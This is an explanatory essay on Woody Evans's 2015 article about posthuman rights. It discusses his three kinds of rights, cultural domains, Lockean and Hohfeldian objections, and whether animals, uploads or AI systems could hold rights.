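# Woody Evans's "Posthuman Rights: Dimensions of Transhuman Worlds" (2015)

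## What is the article, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Posthuman Rights: Dimensions of Transhuman Worlds* (2015) is a short article in political philosophy by Woody Evans, an American librarian who writes about technology and its culture. Evans asks what rights posthumans would have. Posthumans, who do not yet exist, would descend from humans but have abilities so far beyond ours that it would be unclear whether they were still human.

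Evans answers that rights may be the same for every holder in every time and place, but that a being can use them only within a particular culture, and cultures differ in what they allow. Suppose two women in different countries each want to publish criticism of their government. If freedom of expression is a universal right, both women hold it equally, yet one publishes and the other goes to prison. Evans expects that posthumans, whatever rights they hold, will likewise depend on the societies around them for the chance to use those rights.

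To show that people can have a right without being able to use it, Evans quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that to offer political rights to people who are starving, sick and illiterate is "to mock their condition". The passage supports this point, but Berlin had food, medicine and schooling in mind, so it does not show that culture keeps people from using their rights. Evans relies on his own examples for that claim.

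Evans qualifies the first half of his thesis with "may". In the body of the article he calls the universality of natural rights "an underlying assumption", and he adds that people may not have discovered all of these rights yet, or may wrongly believe they have found eternal ones. His argument is about access to rights, and he does not try to persuade anyone who doubts that universal rights exist.

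*Teknokultura*, an open-access journal of the Complutense University of Madrid, published the article in English in volume 12, issue 2, on pages 373 to 384. The journal received the manuscript on 29 April 2015 and accepted it on 12 July. The first page links to an open peer review, in which a journal discloses some of what referees and editors usually keep confidential. Evans was then at Texas Woman's University. According to the journal's page for *Posthuman Rights*, anyone may reuse the text under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) if they credit the source. The argument takes up only seven of the twelve pages, which helps to explain why Evans defines his main terms in a sentence or two each and assumes readers know the background.

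### Transhumanism and the posthuman

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities. Evans defines it with a phrase from the biologist Julian Huxley, "man remaining man, but transcending himself", by realising new possibilities of human nature. He takes the phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), which quotes more of the passage. Writing in 1957, Huxley wanted the whole species to transcend itself, as only scattered individuals had done until then, and he proposed "transhumanism" as a name for the belief that it could. Bostrom thinks this was probably the first use of the word. Bostrom also traces the movement back to rational humanism, the Enlightenment view that people should learn about the world and ground their morality through science and critical reason rather than revelation. Evans discusses these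 roots in several of his papers.

Evans takes his definition of "posthuman" from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom (2003) wrote for the World Transhumanist Association. It defines posthumans as future beings whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". A posthuman therefore need not be clearly non-human, as long as it is unclear by today's standards whether it is human.

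Bostrom notes that "posthuman" does not imply that humans have died out. This fits Evans's article, in which posthumans live alongside ordinary people and have to get on with them. Bostrom also says that becoming posthuman takes radical technological alteration of the brain and body, not just a change in how people think about themselves. A "transhuman" is an intermediate form between human and posthuman, an idea Bostrom considers too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine and computers already qualify. Evans uses the term less cautiously. In his main thought experiment, he calls a woman transhuman because she has a radio chip in her hand that opens locks and pays for coffee.

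Evans gives the Huxley and Bostrom definitions in consecutive sentences, without comment, though they have different implications for rights. In Huxley's definition, man remains man, so if it were the only one, posthuman rights would be human rights, and a person would no more lose them through enhancement than through a hip replacement. Bostrom's definition makes the question hard, because reasonable people could disagree about whether human rights apply at all to the being it describes.

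### Natural rights, civil rights and actor-network theory

A natural right is one that its holder has by nature, whatever the local law. A civil right is one that a person has as a member of a political society. A tourist from Lyon visiting Chicago still has her natural right not to be killed, and she would have it even in a place with no police or courts. She cannot vote for the mayor of Chicago, because that right belongs to the city's citizens, but she can vote in Lyon.

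Evans takes the distinction between natural and civil rights from Thomas Paine, the eighteenth-century pamphleteer, who held in *Rights of Man* that mankind's "natural rights are the foundation of all his civil rights". Paine reasoned that people already have certain rights, such as security, but lack the power to enjoy them alone, and so they pool their strength in a society. Evans does not discuss this reasoning, but it is close to his own thesis that the right exists first and the means of using it are social. He treats natural and civil rights as two of an indefinite number of settings, which he calls domains, in which a being may have rights to be, to do and to have.

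His other main tool is actor-network theory, an approach in sociology that the French scholar Bruno Latour did much to develop. It counts things and animals as actors alongside people, and an actor doesn't need to have intentions. One of Latour's examples is the speed bump. Drivers slow down for it much as they would for a police officer, so an explanation of why traffic is slow on a certain street has to include the bump as well as the council that paid for it and the parents who asked for it.

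Evans takes the word "composition" from Latour's *Reassembling the Social*, along with the idea that technology, animals and the natural world belong to the same social network as people. On this view, every thing, including living beings and "perhaps especially" people, consists of relationships within such networks. Evans then asks the reader to consider that rights and their domains, "as we experience them", might also be compositions.

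Evans's thesis depends on those last four words, which allow him to say that rights themselves stay constant while local relationships make up what a person actually experiences, such as being permitted to speak or being refused entry. Without that qualification, he would be saying that rights are built entirely from cultural materials, and it would be difficult to see what was universal about them.

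Actor-network theory describes who and what makes a difference to an outcome, but making a difference isn't enough to give something rights. A speed bump makes a difference, and no one owes it anything. Evans therefore relies on natural rights to get from "this being is an actor" to "this being has rights." He acknowledges some tension here, since he denies rights to things that are "merely machines" and notes that his reason for doing so conflicts with the theory.

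### What Evans leaves out

Evans states in the abstract that he will not address where rights come from, and this is the paper's largest omission. Philosophers have traced rights to God, to reason, to agreements among people, and to the interests of whoever holds them, and the choice matters for posthumans. If rights come from an agreement, posthumans might have none until they join it, whereas if rights protect interests, posthumans would have them as soon as their lives could go well or badly. Evans writes that posthumans "certainly" have rights in the natural domain, but without an account of the source, his certainty rests on his assumption that natural rights are universal and on an unstated assumption that they extend to posthumans. He also declines to say whether natural rights are the only universal domain, or whether they lie somehow inside all the others.

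Evans never discusses uploads, which are minds transferred from a brain to a computer, although his source does. Two paragraphs after the definition that Evans quotes, Bostrom writes that posthumans could be wholly synthetic artificial intelligences, enhanced uploads, or biological humans after a long series of augmentations. The current version of the FAQ, on the website *What is Transhumanism?*, keeps both the definition and the list. Evans uses only the definition. He describes the posthuman as "the child of the human", which can come about only when humanity directs its own evolution. He remarks in passing that people will "have to wrangle with" recognising rights for artificial life forms, but does not say how they should do it. A writer who cites the article in support of rights for uploads or for artificial intelligence is therefore combining Evans's argument with Bostrom's list, which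 may be a fair inference but is not one that Evans draws.

The article also offers no theory of consciousness or personhood. Evans speaks of a "posthuman person" without saying what makes anyone a person. He comes closest to discussing consciousness when he says that people do not "consciously" engage with machines as agents, but there he is describing the people, not the machines. Many philosophers hold that a being's capacity to feel decides whether it has moral status, meaning that its treatment matters for its own sake. Evans neither adopts nor rejects this view, so he gives no test for telling a new kind of person from a very elaborate tool.

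Evans insists that humans must recognise the rights of posthumans, but he does not draft a statute or treaty clause, or suggest a criterion that a court could apply.

### Evans's other writing on transhumanism

By 2015 Evans had been publishing on transhumanism for eight years, mainly in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He critiques the movement more than he campaigns for it. In these papers he repeatedly complains that people adopt a technique without the ethics or tradition that gave it a purpose.

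For *Singularity Warfare* (2007), Evans searched a database of several hundred military and government periodicals for five terms from the *Transhumanist FAQ*. Of the 5,190 hits, all but 14 were for "artificial intelligence", "biotechnology" or "nanotechnology". The other 14 were for "posthuman" and "transhuman", and ten of those were book reviews. Evans concluded that military thinkers wanted these technologies but were ignorant of transhumanist philosophy, and he hoped its humanism might still soften how armies used the technologies. He later came to see that word counts are a crude measure of influence. In *Singularity Terrorism* (August 2013), he reported that the two rarer terms had gone from 14 appearances to 15, but he withdrew the charge of ignorance. Armies were full of equipment with what he called "transhuman provenance", such as augmented-reality displays, and this equipment was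 inspired by science fiction. He recommended transhumanism to armies as a toolkit for understanding how cheap, widely available technology had given power to small terrorist groups.

Evans sounded quite different four months later in *Swarms Are Hell* (December 2013), which argues that war is contrary to transhumanism, however advanced the weapons. He reasons that transhumanism grew out of humanism and inherits its concern for individual liberty and general well-being, whereas armies alter their own soldiers without needing their consent and kill people who never had a say. "Transhumanism is an ethical enterprise", he writes, and it "has little place in warfare". This is hard to reconcile with the August toolkit, unless one reads the earlier paper as advice about strategy and the later one as a judgement on it.

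*Swarms Are Hell* is also the paper closest to the article on rights. In it, Evans says that transhumanism undeniably emphasizes the idea that individual persons, "whether human or non-human", should have the right to modify themselves with technology. He denies that this gives governments or companies any right to modify their citizens or customers. Two years later, the article again includes the freedom to change one's own identity, among the rights that Evans groups under being. Actor-network theory also appears in the earlier paper, in a half-serious question about whether a drone that exists only to kill has "an anti-social social agency".

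In 2014 Evans turned his complaint on the transhumanists, some of whom had claimed Buddhism as an ally and meditation as a kind of software upgrade for the mind. *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha* argues that Zen, at least, has no such aim. Its seated meditation is not a means to anything, least of all to becoming more than human, and its practitioners attend to the present moment while transhumanists wait for a transformed future. Evans finds closer parallels with Christianity, which also expects the world as we know it to end. He repeats his phrase from the year before with a reservation, writing that transhumanism "is, or tries to be" an ethical enterprise. The same year he published a paper on comic books. Its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, describes superheroes as mostly conservative and their opponents as progressive. He cites the paper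 in the rights article when he wonders why a posthuman Superman would fail to feed the hungry.

Evans borrows the movement's definitions without endorsing its programme. He asks what people who became posthuman and their neighbours would owe one another, but he does not argue that anyone ought to become posthuman.

Evans has continued to write about transhumanism since 2015. *Transhumanism (dot) Mil* (2019) repeats the military survey with 65 search terms, drawn from the titles of 207 articles in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Evans concedes there that the original five terms had little justification. The result hardly changed, with "transhumanism" appearing as a keyword 20 times among millions of records. *Review of On Trans-humanism* (2022) discusses a book by the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner. In the abstract, Evans praises Sorgner for tracing where the movement's ideas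 came from, which is seldom done in the field, and faults him for neglecting "posthuman and ecosystemic sensibilities". A correction to the printed text shows Evans trying out a separate label, "posthuman-T", for the kind of posthuman who comes after the transhuman, where in 2015 he had used only "posthuman".

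## How does Evans classify rights and responsibilities?

Evans divides rights into three kinds, which are rights to be, to do and to have. He also classifies them by the domain in which a being holds them, such as nature, a country or a church. Late in the article he adds the responsibilities that come with using a right in a particular setting.

### Being, doing and having

Evans reaches the three kinds through the idea of liberty. He opens by asking what a right is. Instead of defining it, he quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau's claim in *The Social Contract* that a man who renounces his liberty also renounces his rights and duties as a human being. From then on, Evans treats rights and liberties as much the same and suggests that humans have liberties in three dimensions.

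Being rights cover existing, and keeping or changing aspects of one's identity. Doing rights cover actions, such as expressing an opinion or having children. Having rights cover owning or having access to things, and Evans's examples include clean water, healthcare and weapons for self-defence. He abbreviates the three as BGR, DNR and HVR, and together calls them the "3Rs".

The category of "having" rights is narrower than its name suggests. Evans says few people would claim a right to gold, because it is rare and nobody needs it to survive. People do claim a right to water, and some claim a right to weapons, on the grounds that their lives are at risk without them. He thinks "being" and "doing" rights are more often natural and "having" rights more often civil, apparently because the things available to have differ from place to place.

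Evans presents this classification as a reworking of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who said that people have natural rights to life, liberty and estate. Locke also gave a longer list of life, health, liberty and possessions. Evans puts life under being, along with health, which he regards as a quality of life. He puts liberty under doing, although he admits that it is central to all three kinds, and estate under having.

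Some of Locke's rights fit Evans's categories only loosely. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke says that people are God's workmanship and may not destroy themselves. His right to life is a right to go on living, whereas a being right in Evans's sense also includes a right to become something different, which matters most to anyone who hopes to be posthuman. Locke allows people to "dispose of" their own persons, so he would probably have counted self-alteration as a liberty, which would be a doing right in Evans's scheme.

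Locke's right to property, or "estate", matches Evans's having rights even less closely, because it is mainly a right to keep what one has obtained, while Evans's are mainly rights to obtain what one needs. For Locke, people acquire possessions by working, before any government exists and without anyone's consent. A man who gathers acorns under an oak owns them, and a man who picks up ambergris, a rare substance from whales that nobody needs to stay alive, owns that too.

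The three kinds also depend on one another. A right to water matters because people die without it, so the right to have it depends on the right to be. Locke likewise wrote that people, once born, have a right to their preservation and "consequently to meat and drink". Evans adds that a right to "do" agriculture is "predicated on" the right to have food, presumably meaning that people may farm because they are entitled to eat.

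Evans uses Isaiah Berlin's passage about the starving to show that doing depends on having, since people without food or medicine cannot use a freedom to act. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) discusses the saying that freedom for an Oxford don is very different from freedom for an Egyptian peasant. He finds something true and important behind the saying but calls the phrase itself "political claptrap". He argues that the peasant needs clothes or medicine before personal liberty, but that the liberty the peasant needs is "identical with that of professors, artists, and millionaires".

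Evans introduces the passage from Berlin by saying that freedom and rights are "predicated on survival", which suggests that a man without food might lose his rights. Berlin says only that the man cannot use them. Berlin's version suits Evans better, because Evans's thesis requires the right to stay constant.

### Domains

Evans borrows Paine's account of how the civil domain grows out of the natural one as people pool the rights they cannot enforce alone. In *The Rights of Man*, Paine describes this as exchanging natural rights for civil ones. People keep the rights to think and worship in full because they can exercise them without help. They put the natural right to judge in their own cause into "the common stock", because a verdict is useless to someone who cannot enforce it.

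Evans adds many more domains to these two. Civil rights differ from country to country, so there are as many civil domains as there are countries. Smaller groups can also have their own rules, and he suggests domains that exist only between computer hackers, within a military order, or within a canoe on a private lake. He concludes that there is "in effect an infinite (uncountable) number of domains". His examples support only the weaker claim that nobody could finish the list, because people can always form another group, but that is enough for his scheme.

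One of his extra domains is labour. He takes the idea from Donna Haraway, a theorist of science and feminism, who doubts that rights are the best way to think about animals. In a passage Evans quotes, she complains that talk of rights leads people to look for similarities between themselves and animals, and to offer animals "honorary membership in the expanded abstraction of the Human". She suggests that the category of labour might serve both humans and animals better. Evans says one could "push her suggestion" and give animals being, doing and having rights in a domain of labour rights.

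Haraway (2008), in *When Species Meet*, calls animals "working subjects, not just worked objects". Her examples include dogs with haemophilia that a laboratory in North Carolina used to study the human disease. The dogs' bodies did work for the researchers, and in her view the researchers owed the dogs work in return, beginning with detailed care for them as patients. She also wants the researchers to ask how to use fewer dogs, how to make their lives as full as possible, and whether the experiments should continue at all. She thinks such practices might change more than extending rights would, and she refuses to choose between "inviolable animal rights" and the priority of human good.

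Haraway offers labour as an alternative to rights, but Evans treats it as another domain in which rights exist. The scheme can include almost any relationship in this way, since a domain can exist wherever there are shared expectations. The drawback is that it cannot accommodate the view that rights are sometimes the wrong approach.

### The chip and the stigma

Evans shows how domains work with a thought experiment about a woman with a radio chip in her hand. She helped develop the chip, which also generates soothing beats for stress, and had it surgically implanted in the back of her right hand. Her left palm has a stigma, a wound that appeared by miracle and marks her progress in theosis, the Christian idea of growing into union with God.

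Each hand raises her standing in a different group. A Transhumanist Association rewards her for developing the chip and for daring to implant it in herself. Her church gives her a role because of the wound and lets her go behind the iconostasis, the screen in front of the altar, where other women may not go. Evans labels the church's rights by kind but not the Association's, so the table classifies the Association's by inference from his definitions.

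| | In the Transhumanist Association | In her church |
|---|---|---|
| Being | None clearly stated; perhaps to be in the boys' room at all | To be behind the iconostasis, in a church office |
| Doing | To call meetings to order, sanction members and smoke in the boys' room | To lead prayer |
| Having | To take Association money for conferences abroad | To own and wear a liturgical vestment |
| What the rights are composed of | Silicon, bravery, willfulness and ingenuity | Grace, sex, prayer and blood |

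The last row shows why Evans calls these rights compositions, Latour's word for things made up of relationships. The ingredients of the right to lead prayer include physical objects, traits of character and other people's beliefs, and none of them would produce the right alone. A wound in the palm contributes only because a congregation takes it for a sign from God. The woman's sex is on the list because the privilege is remarkable only in a church that keeps women away from the altar.

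Evans leaves open what happens to a right when one of its components is lost. If the woman's stigma healed, he writes, "we do not know" whether her rights in the church would change. The congregation might decide that the miracle had ended, or that she should keep her office for life because she had once received it. The outcome depends on the church's rules, so knowing the components of a right is not enough to determine it.

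The example also stretches the idea of a being right. At the start of the article, a being right was a right to exist and to keep or change one's identity. Here it is a right to be in a certain place and hold a certain office. Evans says that the woman previously had no being right "in the domain of the neon iconostasis", although she existed before the wound appeared. One could just as easily call walking behind the screen something she does, and wearing a vestment is as much an action as a possession, so the kind of right depends partly on the verb one chooses.

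### Adding responsibilities

Near the end of the article, Evans uses the term "R3Rs" for the three kinds of rights plus the responsibilities that go with them in a given domain. The explanation of where they apply is hard to follow. Evans writes that 3Rs "can exist outside of all domains except" natural rights, while R3Rs exist within every domain except natural rights.

Evans most likely means that a being that belongs to no country, church or club still has rights to be, to do and to have, because it has them by nature and owes nothing in return, but that rights in any other domain come with responsibilities. Evans reasons that no creature is responsible "in general" for being, doing or having, though everyone is responsible for using rights properly in particular settings. A man, a cyborg or a cat has no responsibilities merely for existing, but any of them who becomes a deacon takes on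 responsibilities to that church. On this reading, the woman with the stigma owes her congregation something for her place behind the screen, although Evans does not say what.

The reason is persuasive for being but much less so for doing. People don't have to justify having been born, but they do have to justify hitting someone, even where there are no laws. Locke and Paine, from whom Evans takes his natural rights, both put duties in the domain where he says there are none. Locke thought that the state of nature, the condition of people without a government, already had a law that "obliges every one" not to harm others in their life, health, liberty or possessions. He also thought that a promise between a Swiss and an Indian in the woods of America would bind them both, because keeping faith belongs to people as people "and not as members of society". Paine's definition of natural rights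 includes actions for one's own comfort and happiness only if they do not injure the natural rights of others.

Evans can reply that he means only the responsibilities that come with a position, such as a deacon's duties. The duty not to harm other people would then be separate and could apply everywhere. Nothing in the article rules this out, and it would make his view consistent with his sources again.

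### How well does the scheme hold up?

Evans's scheme is a fairly orthodox way of sorting rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) lists several ways to classify them. One is by the "actions or states or objects" that a right concerns, which are close to Evans's doing, being and having. Another is by why the holder has the right, whether for moral reasons, under a law or by local custom, and Evans's domains sort rights in roughly this way.

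Evans describes the three kinds as a three-dimensional field and says that humans have positions on its axes. The word "dimensions" is a problem because a point on an ordinary graph can move along one axis without moving along the others, while his own examples show that rights are not independent in this way. A man who loses access to water, for instance, will die within days and be unable to exercise any right.

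Philosophers have described how rights support one another without placing them on separate axes. Henry Shue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, calls security and subsistence "basic" rights because nobody can fully enjoy any other right without them. James Nickel separates strong support, where it would be inconsistent to put one right into practice without the other, from weak support, where one right is merely useful to the other. For instance, bodily security strongly supports freedom of assembly, while education weakly supports a fair trial. Evans could adopt these distinctions and give up only the picture of separate axes. He says that the three kinds are interdependent, and labels can be useful even when the things they label overlap.

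Evans's treatment of rights as liberties creates a more serious problem. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, showed that people use the word "right" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of two of them. A person who finds a shell on a beach has a right to pick it up, which means only that she has no duty to leave it there. This is a liberty (Hohfeld preferred "privilege"), and it doesn't oblige anyone else to do anything. An employee's right to her wages is a claim, because her employer has a duty to pay them.

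If a posthuman lives alone on an island with no government, and her right to exist is only a liberty, she does nothing wrong by staying alive. But a sailor who lands there and kills her violates no right of hers, since a liberty puts no duty on him. Thomas Hobbes described the state of nature in these terms, with everyone free to defend themselves and nobody owed protection from attack. Evans insists that humans must recognise the rights of posthumans, so he needs claims rather than liberties. A claim requires someone who has a duty, so it matters a good deal whether his natural domain includes any duties.

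"Having" rights raise the same question. A right to healthcare must be a claim to be worth much, because permission to see a doctor doesn't help if no doctor has to see you. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that without institutions, nobody in particular has the duty to provide such things, whereas everyone can have a duty not to commit assault. Her argument would give Evans a better reason than his own for thinking that "having" rights are more often civil.

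Evans's best answer would be that most familiar rights are bundles. In Hohfeld's analysis, owning a computer includes a liberty to use it, a claim that others leave it alone, and a power to sell or lend it. Evans could say that being, doing and having describe what a bundle is about, and leave others to list its contents. The woman in the Association would then have a power to sanction members, a liberty to smoke where others may not, and probably a claim on the treasurer for her conference money. His distinction between having a right and being able to use it would also hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spy who has clearance to enter a secret facility at home and keeps that permission while in a foreign prison.

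A club's privileges also may not be rights in the sense that natural rights are. The Association could vote to end the woman's privilege of smoking in the boys' room, but a parliament could only violate or fail to protect her natural right not to be killed, not end it. Evans writes that the Association and the church each grant her new rights, but Paine wrote of the individual that "Society grants him nothing", since each member draws on what he put in. It is hard to think of a natural right that anyone could exchange for the smoking privilege.

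Ordinary usage supports Evans here. People speak of a right to castle in chess, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats moral, legal and customary rights as genuine, though each gives reasons only within its own domain. Someone can therefore have a legal right to do what is morally wrong, such as pushing into a checkout queue ahead of a tired parent with triplets. Evans can say the same of rights within his clubs and churches, provided he claims universality only for natural rights.

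But then the thought experiment does not illustrate his main thesis, that rights are constant and culture controls access to them. The woman with the chip and the stigma gains rights that did not exist until two groups created them. A better illustration would start with a right she already had, such as freedom of worship, and follow her from a country that permits her church to one that closes it.

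## Which beings have rights, and what do humans and posthumans owe each other?

According to Evans, animals may have natural rights but not civil ones. Machines have no rights in any of his domains, as long as they are only machines. Posthumans have natural rights, and they can also have civil rights if people can still recognise them as human.

### Animals and machines

Evans says that people sometimes credit animals with natural rights, and that animals "may" have natural rights to be, to do and to have. But he struggles to think of an animal with civil rights, since people protect animals from torture but do not let them hold public office. His two exceptions are Incitatus, the Roman emperor Caligula's horse, and Duke, a dog who was a joke candidate in Cormorant, Minnesota.

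Eligibility for public office is a poor test of who has civil rights. Like an animal, a six-year-old cannot be mayor, but she can inherit a house. Laws against cruelty to dogs also differ from country to country, as civil rights do in Evans's scheme. He could have said that animals have a few civil rights without weakening his argument.

Evans is suspicious of the usual ways of separating humans from animals. He takes two examples from Haraway's discussion of the philosopher Jacques Derrida. One is that only humans can be murdered, while other creatures are merely killed, and the other is that only humans respond, while other creatures react. Evans calls this "a kind of realmetaphysik", apparently by analogy with realpolitik. In his account, people feel empathy for animals but find they can't give them real rights, so they settle on a definition that eases the discomfort.

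Evans is less suspicious of the line between people and machines. He writes that people are not as squeamish about robots, expert systems and neural networks, and still understand them as machinery. Software can imitate a person, as with the Japanese virtual pop singer Hatsune Miku, but as a tool it shares "essential qualities with wheels and hammers". Evans concludes that such things have no rights in any domain so long as they are "merely machines", because people do not consciously engage with them as agents or social actors.

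This argument confuses what a machine is with how people treat it. If a machine lacks rights because of what it is, Evans needs to name the quality that robots and hammers share and hens lack, and he doesn't. If it lacks rights because nobody treats it as an agent, then rights depend on other people's attitudes. But slave owners treated people as tools, and on Evans's own view of natural rights, the slaves had those rights anyway. Basing rights on attitudes would also have the strange result that a chatbot thousands of lonely people confide in has a stronger claim to rights than an identical program running unnoticed in a warehouse.

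Evans himself raises another objection, drawn from actor-network theory. According to the theory, machines are social actors, and no one can sensibly separate a network's human elements from the rest. If the theory is right, his stated reason for excluding machines fails. He says only that it "complicates" the position of machines, then moves on to his claim that rights are compositions.

The objection defeats Evans's reason but not necessarily his conclusion, because one can call a speed bump an actor without giving it rights. But he never gives a better reason. On the last page of the argument, he hopes that people will better understand what rights and duties hold among humans, posthumans, animals and machines, all of which he calls composites. This suggests he isn't sure that machines could never have rights.

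### What gives a posthuman rights?

Evans reasons that if animals might have natural rights, then "maybe other kinds of non-human beings could, too". Two pages later, he says posthumans "certainly" have them, even if they are more animal or machine than human. He gives no argument for this added certainty.

Evans repeatedly appeals to kinship. He calls posthumans "our posthuman kin" and "the child of the human", and calls ordinary people their "fellow humans". To have civil rights, posthumans must also be enough like us for their society to recognise their humanity, and Evans thinks the number of domains in which they have rights may depend on "how human" they are. He does not ask whether a posthuman can suffer or reason.

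Evans gives the example of a posthuman so full of machinery that she cannot move or communicate, and who smells strongly of pickled fish. Her society may refuse to let her run for office, by law or by violence, but Evans says it would do so "wrongly". She evidently has the right to run even though she cannot speak, just as a paralysed man who cannot speak is still a citizen. The word "wrongly" also suggests that her rights depend on whether people could recognise her humanity, even if they don't. If civil rights belonged only to those a society had already accepted, it would not be wrong to exclude her.

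Another of Evans's posthumans, a gay woman, has changed much less. She may be unable to marry in her Persian village because she is gay, "not because she is a ...". In the civil domain, then, a posthuman can expect the same rights as an ordinary human in her position. Evans does not write "wrongly" this time, though he could have if he thinks the right to marry is based on a natural right. He doesn't say whether it is.

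### Can a universal right be at risk?

Evans says that posthumans certainly have natural rights, but that these rights are threatened if posthumans become too alien for humans to comprehend. Posthumans, he writes, "must not become more alien to humans than animals or machines are". This passage is the hardest in the article to reconcile with his thesis, because natural rights were supposed to be the ones that never change.

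Evans's best reply is his distinction between having a right and being able to use it. An incomprehensible posthuman could keep her rights even if the people around her failed to honour them, perhaps without malice. For example, people can't respect her freedom of expression if they can't tell when she is expressing something.

Much of what Evans writes supports this reading. In the abstract, he describes rights as constant and only access to them as cultural. He insists that humans "must recognize the rights of posthumans", which implies that these rights exist before anyone recognises them.

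Elsewhere Evans writes as though recognition created rights. He speaks of "granting" posthumans rights, and suggests that rights may be "won within domains". This is harmless for civil rights, because legislatures do create them. But it is a problem in the natural domain, where he denies machines any rights because of how people engage with them. If human attitudes can determine whether a machine has rights, it is hard to see why they could not do the same for a posthuman whom people have come to regard as a machine.

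The limit on alienness is also odd because Evans's being rights include a right to change one's identity, so a posthuman who used that right freely might put all her other rights at risk. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, would not find her unusual. He thinks posthumans may have concerns "that we cannot fathom", and might share memories directly and have less sharply bounded minds than ours. If two of them shared most of their memories, others might not know whether to treat them as one holder of rights or two.

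### Applying the criteria to uploads and artificial intelligence

Evans does not apply his criteria to uploads or artificial intelligence. Doing so would extend his argument, but it is worth trying because Bostrom counts both as possible posthumans.

To make an upload, one would scan the connections in a person's brain and run the same computations on a computer. Bostrom also describes a gradual method, in which artificial parts replace neurons one at a time until the whole cortex is artificial.

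Suppose a retired teacher in Leeds becomes an upload and thinks a thousand times faster than before. She meets Evans's criteria well because she comes from a human, she has a human's memories, and a council official who talked to her for five minutes would probably recognise her as a person. On his account, she would have natural rights and a fair claim to the same civil rights as other people in Leeds.

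Whether the teacher still owns her house is less clear, because that depends on whether she is the same person. Bostrom reports a widely accepted view that people survive so long as they keep certain patterns, such as their memories and values, and their earlier stages help to cause their later ones. On this kind of view, if technicians transfer the teacher's mind to one computer, the upload is her. But if they transfer it to two, the philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir points out in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), the uploads cannot both be her, since they are not identical to each other. Neither has the better claim, so it seems that neither is her, and a technician could end her existence by making a second upload.

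This is less of a problem for Evans's scheme than one might expect. Each copy would come from a human and be as recognisable as the other, so each could claim a natural right not to be killed, whether or not she was the original teacher. It would be harder to settle who keeps the teacher's house, pension and marriage, since both copies would claim them. The council would also need new voting rules. Bostrom notes that uploads could reproduce extremely quickly by copying themselves. A candidate who could do this could make enough copies of herself to win a majority.

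An AI system with no human original is a harder case, but Evans most likely did not mean to count it as posthuman. He writes that posthumanity "can only come to be through the self-direction of evolution by humanity", and people who build a new kind of machine are not directing human evolution any more than people who breed a new kind of dog are. He also mentions artificial life forms separately from posthumans, and in his 2022 review he wrote of an "after-transhuman posthuman", who comes at the end of a human line. One could stretch his wording to cover AI, since people design such systems, and he speaks of a "parent human culture" that an AI trained on human writing would share.

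AI could still have rights under Evans's account. He allows that animals may have natural rights, and animals do not descend from humans, so he cannot require human descent for natural rights. He does exclude mere machines, but his phrase "so long as" leaves open the possibility that a machine could become something more, though he does not say what it would have to become.

If artificial parts replaced the teacher's neurons one at a time, Evans would be certain that she still had natural rights, however much of her was machine. He has no settled answer for a system that engineers built from scratch to think and behave exactly as she does. The two differ only in their history. History can matter a great deal to what people owe one another, as parents owe more to their own children than to strangers' children, but it is a strange basis for a right not to be destroyed.

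### Husbandry and the child born adult

Evans explains what humans owe to posthumans through the idea of husbandry. He traces the word, which now suggests farming, to an Old Norse word for the master of a house, and uses it to mean the care of a household, its land and everyone who lives there. A good husband protects and increases what he has, like the man in Swift who can grow two ears of corn where one grew before. The increase must also let others thrive, and Evans remarks that producing more hens more efficiently is not "thriving for henhood".

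Evans gives the example of his own father, who had three acres. His father owed it to his neighbours not to foul the land, to the uncles to work with them on the firewood in summer, and to the forest not to cut too many trees. Sparing the trees also served his family, who would need wood the next year. Evans thinks that such responsibilities are "probably always slightly out of balance", and he wonders whether they right themselves, as Adam Smith might have said they do.

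Husbandry is an attractive way to think about beings who do not exist yet, because people alive now will decide much about the world that posthumans enter. But it also implies mastery and ownership. Evans sees this danger and denies that people own posthumans as they have come to own hens. He says that the posthuman, though a child of the human, will be "immediately adult", with an adult's rights and responsibilities from the moment it exists. Parents may send a six-year-old to bed because she cannot yet judge for herself. Nobody would have that authority over a posthuman, so humans would have to do most of their husbandry before the posthuman exists.

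Bostrom is more specific about this kind of duty. He says that anyone who sets out to create a being capable of taking over the planet has an obligation to ensure that it has humane inclinations. He adds that the builders of a superintelligent machine should have to make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternatives.

Evans's image of a child born adult fits that machine better than it fits many posthumans. A woman of sixty who becomes posthuman through a long series of implants was already an adult with the right to vote before the change, and she mainly needs other people not to take that right away.

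### Do posthuman rights depend on responsibilities?

In the abstract, Evans writes that the rights of posthumans will be "dependent on human and posthuman responsibilities". In the body, however, he writes that humans must recognise those rights "whether posthumans have responsibilities toward humans or not". He also reverses the order of dependence, saying that posthumans' natural and civil rights must be recognised before they can have any responsibilities in the civil domain.

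Part of the conflict disappears if Evans means in his abstract that access to rights depends on responsibilities. A posthuman can use her rights only if her neighbours meet their responsibility to recognise them, which is his main thesis. Her own responsibilities are harder to fit into this reading. A society might suspend some of her civil rights if she broke the rules that came with them, as a court can take away a reckless driver's licence. But if it made her right not to be killed depend on good behaviour, it would give up the idea that she has that right by nature.

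Where the two statements conflict, the one in the body is the better guide to Evans's view. It fits his warning that nobody should give posthumans responsibilities without also giving them rights, and he offers no argument for the abstract's version.

### Superman and the leash

Evans expects people to argue more about what posthumans owe "regular folks" as posthumans grow in power and number. He says people may keep wondering why a posthuman Superman doesn't feed the world's hungry, or at least permanently fix Suicide Slum in his own city, Metropolis.

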